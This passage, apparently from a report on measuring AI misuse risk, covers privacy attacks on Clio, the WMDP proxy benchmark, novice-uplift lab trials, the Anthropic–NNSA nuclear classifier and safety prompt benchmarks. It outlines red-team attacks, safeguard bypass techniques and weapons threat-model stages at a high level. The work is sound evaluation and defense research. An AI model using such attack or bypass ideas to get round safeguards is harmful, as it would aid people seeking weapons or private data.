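Researchers use WildChat much as fraud researchers use the public card data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, then repeated the analysis on WildChat because the Bing data could not be released. But results from WildChat don't always transfer to other data. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot first tried their questions on WildChat, where people chat more casually and creatively than they do with Claude. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

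Researchers disagree about how well informal protections work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to expose a particular user. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real service, partly because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know. The Imperial College audit doesn't settle this, because it modeled an attacker who works only from published data.

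Google's Urania, which summarizes chatbot conversations, has a formal privacy guarantee. The system groups similar conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a language model describes the group using only the most common keywords. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers could use these summaries to detect violations of safety policies.

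The fixed list could also help keep dangerous information out of the descriptions. A developer could remove dangerous terms from the list in advance, and a keyword outside the list would never reach the model that writes the descriptions. The developer would still need to check the descriptions, because that model could add dangerous details from its own knowledge.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, someone who was 50% sure that a particular conversation was in the data could become at most 51% sure. This protection is far stronger than that of the BAF suite, which used a budget of 10,000 per column.

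Misuse may be too rare for such a strict setting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002%, or about five conversations. At that rate, 2.1 million conversations would contain 42, fewer than the 50 that Tucker-Ray and colleagues required to report a group. Even if the developer used the whole budget of 0.04 on that one count, the count would be off by 25 on average.

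A larger sample, such as 100 million conversations, would contain about 2,000 violations, so an error of 25 would hardly matter. Outsiders would have a reliable figure for how common the misuse is, but they would still need example requests to test a model or its safeguards.

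## Replacing dangerous questions with safer proxies

An evaluator who can't publish a dangerous question can publish a closely related one as a proxy. Using a proxy assumes that a model that knows the related facts will usually know the dangerous ones too. The public benchmark WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists entirely of proxy questions. Like simulated payments, these questions leave out the confidential material, so their value depends on whether the results also hold for the real material.

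### Writing questions from threat models

Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing WMDP's 4,157 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and how a language model could help with them. They then wrote questions that an attacker might face at those stages.

| Subject | Questions | Stages in the threat model |
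|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | Choosing a threat, designing it, building it, testing it, learning from the results, release |
| Computer security | 2,225 | Gathering information, finding weaknesses and preparing exploits, breaking in, keeping control |
| Chemistry | 412 | Obtaining materials, synthesis, purification and checking, transport, deployment |

Almost two-thirds of the computer security questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing exploits, and only 21 concern gathering information. Li and colleagues focused on exploits because writing an exploit is often the hardest part of an attack, and much less skilled people can use it once someone has packaged it.

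WMDP covers the middle of three levels of knowledge. Below it is general science, which a model should keep, and above it are things like instructions for making a weapon, which nobody should publish. The questions in the middle relate to the dangerous level in one of three ways:

- A precursor comes earlier on the same path. Research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a precursor to developing new viruses.
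- A neighbor belongs to the same topic but is less sensitive. Questions about chemical synthesis range from harmless to very dangerous, so the writers chose some near the boundary.
- A component is one part of a dangerous whole. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover one of these alone.

### Removing sensitive questions

At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of every question. In a separate check for danger, subject experts flagged any question they judged too sensitive, and the team immediately excluded it. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls on weapons and dual-use technology.

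Li and colleagues also left out some topics entirely. They consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas to cover, and write that a public benchmark can't even list every area of dual-use biology. They added no information about releasing pandemic pathogens beyond what is in the questions on historical attacks. For the building stage, they mostly chose knowledge that a low-skilled person could find through routine online searches.

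The experts judged the questions one at a time, which can miss dangerous combinations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use" and rely on the same review to reduce that risk.

### Evidence that the proxy tracks more dangerous knowledge

The review identified 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues withheld them and used them for a transfer test, comparing two models' accuracy on these questions with the same models' accuracy on the public ones.

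The researchers tested each model before and after unlearning, which alters a model to remove its knowledge of a subject. Their method, CUT, pushes the model's internal activity on biology papers towards that of a novice. CUT used the papers that the public questions were based on, but not the questions themselves.

| Model | Public biology questions, before unlearning | Public biology questions, after unlearning |
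|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% |

Guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues plot the results on the withheld questions and describe them as similar to those on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The result is encouraging, but the test was small. With only 122 questions, each withheld score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. There were also only four comparisons, which unlearning split into two high and two low. Any set of virology questions might have shown the same pattern, because CUT removed much more than dangerous knowledge. On a general virology exam, Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 22.9% and Yi-34B from 56.6% to 27.7%, both close to chance.

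A harder test would compare many unaltered models and check whether they ranked in the same order on the public and withheld questions, as Jensen and colleagues did with six types of detector for SynthAML. The withheld questions also came from the same project as the public ones and used the same format. Li and colleagues did not test withheld questions for chemistry or computer security. They also overstate their result when they say it shows that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. It shows that the altered models answered fewer sensitive questions correctly, and the knowledge needed to answer them is only part of what an attacker needs.

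### What low and high scores mean

Li and colleagues are more careful about interpreting a single score. They write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps for making a weapon.

A low score most strongly suggests that a model lacks dangerous knowledge when the questions cover precursors or components. A model that doesn't understand one part of a cyberweapon probably can't build the whole thing, but it could miss a neighboring fact and still know the dangerous one. A low score may also be temporary. When Li and colleagues used CUT on an open model and then trained it further on computer security text, its score recovered. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, could retrain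 it in the same way.

A simpler reason high scores can be misleading is that some questions give away their answers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, showed three models only the answer options for 1,273 WMDP biology questions. All three chose correctly on the same 405 questions (32%), compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently. A model that got those 405 right and guessed the rest would score about 49%, so a score of 50% may reflect very little knowledge of biology. Some of the 405 may still test knowledge, since a model might recognize the only true statement among the four. The study provides a version with only the remaining 868 questions.

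Even knowledgeable AI agents may not make good decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from ordinary drug discovery and genomics research. Each agent received the records a laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but often failed to apply it. The grading may be a little harsh, because another experiment could also have been reasonable.

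A common objection to knowledge tests is that attackers are held back mainly by a lack of materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to obtain, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get round the obstacles. This is a good reason to keep testing knowledge, but it also means the same score can indicate different levels of danger at different times.

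### Where models score now

Recent reports give WMDP scores for several open-weight models. The table compares some of them with GPT-4, the strongest model in the original study.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | Meta |
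| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | Meta |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 78.2% | Reflection |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 77.5% | Reflection |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.0% | Reflection |
| Beam | – | 62.4% | Reflection |

The two recent reports used a smaller version of the benchmark, with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, so comparisons with GPT-4 are approximate. Neither report includes the strongest closed models.

The biology questions no longer separate the best models in the table. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b differ by 0.1 points, and each score has a margin of error of almost two points. The best biology score is only about five points above GPT-4's, while the best chemistry score is more than 18 points above GPT-4's. The chemistry questions still separate strong models from weaker ones, but the top three are within 1.2 points of each other, and with 408 questions the margin of error is about four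 points.

Akhtar and colleagues developed an index of this kind of saturation, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes:

saturation = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the top models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An R of 0.5 gives an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation, while an R of 3 gives an index of almost zero. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation on this index.

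A saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter. Li and colleagues suggested that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger a more thorough evaluation by biosecurity experts. This saves effort only while some models score below the threshold. If every new model scores above it, evaluators need another way to decide which ones to examine first.

### How Reflection used WMDP for Beam

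In its *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company Reflection (2026) used the WMDP chemistry questions as one test of whether its open-weight model, Beam, could help someone make a chemical weapon. For each question, the evaluators compared the probabilities that Beam assigned to the letters A to D and counted the most likely letter as its answer. Beam is designed for reasoning but couldn't work through the questions first, so the score may understate its knowledge.

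Reflection says the test doesn't show whether a model would give harmful help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. The company combined the score with other evidence and rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", its term for no material increase over comparable open-weight models.

Beam's score of 62.4% is low for a recent model, but it is far above guessing and slightly above GPT-4's score in 2024, so it is weak evidence that Beam lacks the knowledge. The rating depends more on the comparison with other open models, and that baseline rises whenever someone releases a more capable one. A series of models could therefore each pass this test while the knowledge available to attackers kept growing.

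For biology, Reflection used several tests from SecureBio. On the three multiple-choice tests, Beam ranked higher as the subject came closer to dangerous work.

| Subject of the test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th |
| Practical virology, without explicitly hazardous material | 52% | Tied for 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens of concern | 61% | 1st |

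Kimi K3 scored almost 11 points higher than Beam on a test of routine biology but one point lower on a test about human pathogens. An evaluator who had only the first test would probably have underestimated Beam's knowledge of the more dangerous subject. Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little, because the top five models were within a point of each other on 100 questions. Reflection also counted refusals on that test as wrong answers, so a model that refused more often could rank lower despite knowing more. Beam's lead didn't extend to agent tasks. It came 11th on both tasks that Reflection took from ABC-Bench, which concern obtaining and reconstructing controlled DNA.

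### Harmless stand-ins for laboratory skill

Questions can't measure whether a person could carry out an experiment with a model's help. Researchers can study this safely by giving people tasks that need similar skills but use harmless materials.

The largest such study is a trial by the research group Active Site, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to language models as well as the internet. The other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks:

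1. Measuring small volumes of dye
2. Growing human cells
3. Assembling pieces of DNA
4. Producing a virus
5. Measuring the amount of an RNA molecule

The middle three tasks stood in for the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, the bacteria were a safe laboratory strain, and the cells had tested negative for human pathogens. The researchers also made the tasks biologically unrelated, so the products of one didn't lead to anything dangerous in the next. This partly solves the problem of harmless tasks combining into something harmful, although the skills still transfer.

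Only 4 of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance. It also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

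The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the main tasks. Because so few participants did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models were useless.

The study does show that proxy questions can exaggerate practical help. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

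Novices seem to gain much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only internet search on biology benchmarks. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, reports that those with models consistently did better, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. In one virology task, the researchers gave novices the published paper that contained the key method, which probably reduced the models' advantage. Real cyberattacks are also carried out on computers, so practice challenges may be closer to the real risk. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of this kind with 157 participants.

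### What went wrong in the laboratory trial

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reexamined the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations and found that part of the result has an explanation other than novices' inability to learn hands-on skill from text. Some people had taken the result as evidence that this inability protects against misuse.

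In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list before assembling them. Choosing the pieces needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants with language models as choosing correctly because their requests included the right pieces. But many had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

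The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. They expect future trials to find more benefit, but can't be sure how much, because the participants who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the hands-on stage anyway.

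Reflection's test of Beam's practical help was much smaller and involved no laboratory work. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus from a past pandemic, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans on 14 points, using a guide that left out several key steps for safety reasons, so a plan could score well and still lack something essential.

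Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices meaningful help, but no group worked without a model for comparison. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, while the other nine in that group scored about ten points combined. An average could easily hide that person, who may be the one an evaluator should worry about most.

### Recalibrating proxies as models improve

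The main objection to proxies is that they become worse measures of the real risk over time. WMDP's questions are fixed, while models, threats and laboratory tools keep changing. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that a newer model has probably seen in training, so it may remember the answer without understanding it. Developers can also train models to score low on the proxy. If they remove a model's knowledge of the topics WMDP covers but miss some more dangerous ones, the score will fall further than the risk. Li and colleagues warn that using only WMDP could create "a false sense of model safety".

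One possible remedy is to keep checking the proxy against a withheld set of dangerous questions. Whoever holds that set could run each new generation of models on both, or let approved evaluators do so under managed access. Suppose past models scored about the same on both sets, but a new one scores 50% on the public questions and 80% on the withheld ones. The evaluators would know that the public score now understated the risk, and could write new proxies to bring the two scores back in line.

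This would work better with a different withheld set from the one Li and colleagues used. If scores on the 122 questions track WMDP, a model that scores 86% on the public questions will score about the same on the private ones, and both sets will be saturated. The withheld questions would need to be harder, and someone would have to replace them regularly. There should also be more of them, because at 86% accuracy, reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 1,200 questions, ten times as many as Li and colleagues had. For WMDP itself, they suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, which would also help supply replacements for a withheld set.

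Even a perfect match would show only that the proxy tracked dangerous knowledge. Once most models have that knowledge, the risk depends more on whether they can choose the right experiment, correct a novice's mistakes and give good advice for weeks at a time. Only trials with people test this directly, and they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by November the models it tested were out of date. Between trials, evaluators could give new models the exact steps at which earlier participants had failed because of bad advice. Choosing the right DNA pieces is a good example because it takes only a computer and anyone can check the answer.

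## Generating test prompts from shared risk indicators

Testing a misuse classifier requires realistic messages, both harmful and harmless, rather than the proxy questions used to measure what a model knows. Real examples are in users' private conversations, and for some subjects only a government knows which details are dangerous. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It had developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that oversees the country's nuclear stockpile, and the two tested it on invented prompts.

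### How the NNSA and Anthropic avoided sharing secrets

The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share the most obvious test material.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. The agency then drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. The indicators probably work much like fraud typologies, which are general enough to share but specific enough to help someone recognize fraud.

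Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more, some concerning and some benign, and ran the classifier on them. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the prompts' correct labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response and repeated the cycle. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the company protected users' privacy by generating the prompts, more than 300 in all, instead of using real conversations.

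The expert check is an advantage over most fraud simulators because someone who knows the classified material can tell Anthropic that a label is wrong without revealing the classified reason. But the test is still partly circular. The NNSA's indicators shaped the classifier and its examples shaped the prompts, so the score would not have dropped if both had omitted a route to a weapon. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final scores came from new prompts or from prompts already used to revise the classifier.

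The method also depends on the two organizations continuing to cooperate. In March 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the agency, but it would have nobody with the same knowledge to update the indicators or check new prompts.

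### What zero false alarms can prove

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described these as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, and Axios later corrected the story.

The three figures together reveal the mix of prompts. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the share of prompts that were harmful:

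0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

h = 0.038 / 0.052 = 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. If there were 300 prompts, that means about 219 were harmful and 81 were benign. A classifier that labeled every prompt as harmful would have been about 73% accurate, so the 96.2% is less impressive than it sounds.

Eighty-one prompts are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)⁸¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of prompts and gives 3.7%. Seeing no false alarms is therefore compatible with a classifier that flags one in 27 benign nuclear conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that developers publish such limits, which they can calculate from numbers they already have.

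Kaur also explains why generated prompts may be worth less than their number suggests. If many prompts are variations on a few originals, a classifier that gets one right will probably get its relatives right too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the average size of a family of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the benign prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 (both figures are invented). The divisor would be 1.9, so the 81 prompts would count as about 43 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 7%.

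How closely the benign prompts resemble harmful ones also matters. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes classifiers designed to catch harmful requests before an AI agent acts on them. In the first test, the harmless requests left out the harmful topic, and a simple program using only short strings of characters reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. The researchers then added 296 harmless requests on the same topics, such as asking for help with fact-checking. After retraining, the classifiers caught at least 98.4% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 5%. The researchers still don't consider the classifiers ready for live monitoring, partly because a language model wrote the harmless requests and the requests followed fixed templates.

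The announcement doesn't include Anthropic's benign prompts, so outsiders can't tell how hard it was to avoid false alarms on them. It would have been easy if most were about power stations and radiotherapy, but much harder if they were questions from arms-control researchers or novelists.

### How rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a genuine attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon (an invented figure, probably much too high). A million conversations would include 100 attempts, and the classifier would catch about 95 if it performed as well as it did in the test. The number of false alarms would depend on its false positive rate.

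| False positive rate | Attempts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | 36,996 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 91.3% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 51.3% |

Even a 1% false positive rate would make more than 99% of the alarms false. The rate would have to be 0.01% for about half of the alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low with the rule of three would take about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

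*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found the same pattern when GPT-4.1 checked other models' output for hidden intentions, such as political framing. When only 5% of cases contained these intentions, the share of its alarms that were correct fell sharply.

General-purpose classifiers have the same difficulty. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for reviewing logged conversations that catches 78.6% of harmful requests when allowed to flag up to 5% of safe ones. The next best model tested caught 66.1%. But at that limit, the classifier could wrongly flag up to 50,000 of every million safe requests, far more than most teams could read.

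The table is probably too pessimistic for a nuclear classifier, because it applies the same false positive rate to every conversation. A request for a soup recipe is much less likely to trigger a false alarm than a question about uranium. Suppose only 1,000 of the million conversations concern nuclear topics, including the 100 attempts, and the classifier never flags any of the others. A 1% false positive rate on the 900 harmless nuclear conversations would produce nine false alarms alongside 95 correct ones. A developer therefore needs to know how much of its harmless traffic is close to the dangerous subject, and a generated test set can't measure that.

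### False alarms about the news

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing current events.

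More generated prompts might have prevented some of these errors, but nobody can write test prompts about news that hasn't happened yet. Fraud detectors have a similar problem when customers' habits change after a bank collects its data.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught some of the company's own red teamers, staff who test its systems by acting as attackers. They didn't know the classifier was running, which makes the test fairer. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, so those prompts may have resembled the synthetic ones more than a careful attacker's would. Anthropic says the classifier performed well in live use but gives no rates for missed attempts or false alarms.

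A developer can easily measure false alarms on live traffic because almost every conversation is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a broader Anthropic safeguard on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. At the base rate used above, 5,000 conversations would probably contain no genuine attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measured refusals during a later version's first week of live use.

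Missed attempts are much harder to count because they don't set off an alarm. This can make a classifier's benefits and drawbacks hard to compare, since the developer measures them on different material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier the company trained to block one reported technique for bypassing the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported, while ordinary programmers will notice the extra false alarms every day.

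### Khlaaf's objection to the nuclear classifier

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". According to the institute, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

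Anthropic justifies the classifier by arguing that the physics behind nuclear reactors can also be misused to develop weapons, and that models may become able to provide dangerous technical knowledge as they grow more capable. On this view, a model might work out part of a weapon design from published science, so the case for the classifier doesn't depend on Claude having seen any secrets.

Khlaaf's argument is strong for facts that nobody could easily derive, such as measurements from weapons tests. It's weaker for calculations, troubleshooting and planning, where a capable model could help someone who had only public sources. The classifier's scores can't settle the disagreement because they measure whether it recognizes dangerous requests, not whether Claude's answers would be useful. Finding that out would require testing Claude itself, with judges who know the secrets.

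The objection also doesn't undermine the method of sharing. Other agencies could use risk indicators and synthetic prompts for subjects where the models' knowledge is less in doubt.

### Public sets of generated prompts

Outsiders can't rerun the NNSA test, but other researchers have published generated prompts that anyone can use. In 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released a trial version of a safety benchmark with 43,090 prompts. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), experts wrote 725 sentence fragments describing harmful activities or views, and the team inserted them into templates to generate the prompts. The fragment "run an online scam", for example, becomes a request for instructions, a question about the likely consequences and a question about whether it's a good idea.

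This gives an average of 59 prompts per fragment. If results for prompts from the same fragment had a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction would make the 43,090 prompts equivalent to about 6,300 independent ones. That is still a large test, but it covers only 725 ideas.

Vidgen and colleagues left out specialist terms and information that could help someone cause harm. This let them publish the prompts openly but, as they acknowledge, made the test less effective. Someone who knows enough to cause harm would probably ask about a particular material or technique, which these prompts never do. The team also left out requests whose danger depends on context, and kept the models' answers private. They warned that the prompts might not be very realistic because they had no reliable data on how people misuse AI. They expected later versions to be less open.

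ClearHarm, from the research organization FAR.AI, is much smaller and concentrates on weapons. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest categories of request that a model should always refuse. They chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, then had Claude write examples with varied grammar. They describe the resulting 179 prompts as enough for evaluation but not for training, and invited others to build larger sets.

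They wanted requests that are useful only for causing harm, because many older benchmarks include requests that an attacker can easily make innocent. One such request is for a bot that posts hate speech on social media. If the attacker deletes the word "hate", the request becomes acceptable, but the answer is just as useful to the attacker. A model that answers the edited version hasn't necessarily failed.

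ClearHarm is therefore good for testing whether a trick makes a model answer something it clearly shouldn't. But it has no benign prompts, so it can't measure false alarms, and it omits the ambiguous requests that a sophisticated attacker would be most likely to send. It's also small enough that, by the rule of three, a model that refused all 179 prompts could still answer up to 1.7% of similar ones.

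### Comparing generated prompts with real ones

Recent studies have compared artificial prompts with real messages, though mostly for ordinary conversations or less dangerous kinds of harm. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries.

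Prompts that test for attacks should look different from ordinary use, so this difference doesn't show that they are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

The wording of artificial messages may matter less than their subject. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on 184 pairs, each containing a harmful post from the web forum 4chan and a language model's rewrite of it, and found no significant difference. But every rewrite kept the meaning of the real post, so the comparison couldn't detect the kind of error Anthropic found, in which people talked about something the test's designers hadn't anticipated.

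A developer could share rewritten misuse requests in the same way. The rewrites would preserve what attackers really ask about, which prompts written from a list of indicators might miss. They would also preserve any dangerous details, and perhaps enough of a user's story to identify the user.

Other researchers have tried to make generated prompts harder. *NodeSyn* (2026) compared self-harm prompts generated by a structured method with simpler generated prompts and human-written ones. Three safety classifiers all flagged significantly more of the responses to the structured prompts. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system closer to a fraud simulator, in which artificial personas write harmful comments. The majority vote of human annotators was correct for 96 of 100 sampled comments, but the comments were harder for automatic detectors than those in existing benchmarks. These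 methods can expose weaknesses in a classifier, but as with AMLworld's simulated laundering, difficult tests aren't necessarily realistic.

OpenAI has tried starting with real conversations instead. Its *Deployment Simulation* describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's answer and having a new model write another. OpenAI uses how often the new model misbehaves as a forecast, then checks it against live traffic after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the study used about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the live data.

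*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The study measured misbehavior by the model, so it doesn't directly show how well a classifier would detect misuse by people. But it does show that a difficult test can still be a poor guide to how often something happens in live use.

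Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. They could replay public ones such as WildChat, but OpenAI warns that people's use of AI has changed so much in the past few years that older conversations may not reveal the same failures.

Replaying conversations also misses very rare events. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The study suggests sampling more of the conversations where a failure is likely, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling.

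A developer could use the same idea to find attempts that its classifier misses. In the nuclear example, about five missed attempts would be among roughly a million conversations, so reading 10,000 at random would probably find none. Reading the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest suspicion scores might find several. Reviewers would still need to read some low-scoring conversations, because any attempt that completely fooled the classifier would be among them.

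## Releasing data in tiers and withholding the most dangerous part

An owner of dangerous material can publish the parts that are safe and show the rest only to people it has checked, instead of replacing the material with proxies or generated prompts. Biosecurity researchers did this in October 2025 with a study of the software that screens DNA orders. Anyone can read the results in the journal *Science*, but readers must apply for the most sensitive data.

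### The Paraphrase Project's test data

Scientists can order the DNA that encodes a new protein from a company, which first runs the order through screening software. The software looks for DNA that could produce a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether this software could recognize dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Microsoft, which co-led the study, calls it the Paraphrase Project. The study resembles testing a misuse classifier, because both use disguised requests to find out what a detector misses.

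The project began in late 2023 with one toxin, ricin. Virtually all the redesigned versions passed screening, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The researchers later extended the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, with between a few hundred and about two thousand versions of each. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so the labels in the test data are predictions, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

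The software's makers wrote patches that greatly improved detection. In a Microsoft podcast, Bruce Wittmann recalled that the original problem had been fixed in the major screening systems within a week or two. The team then spent 18 months to two years working out what to publish. The team told the DNA companies about the weakness and the patches in about July 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared.

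Some of the experts it consulted thought nobody could build defenses without the details, while others would have shared nothing. James Diggans, a co-author who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, says in his slides *DNA synthesis screening* that the most cautious reviewers usually have an outsized influence, because authors often keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied. But *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

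Diggans suggests that reviewers would argue more productively if they graded information by how hard it is to find. His scale starts with facts that turn up in a trivial web search, followed by facts that take an hour to find, then ideas a reader could piece together from three published papers, and finally things only deep experts know.

### What the tiers contain

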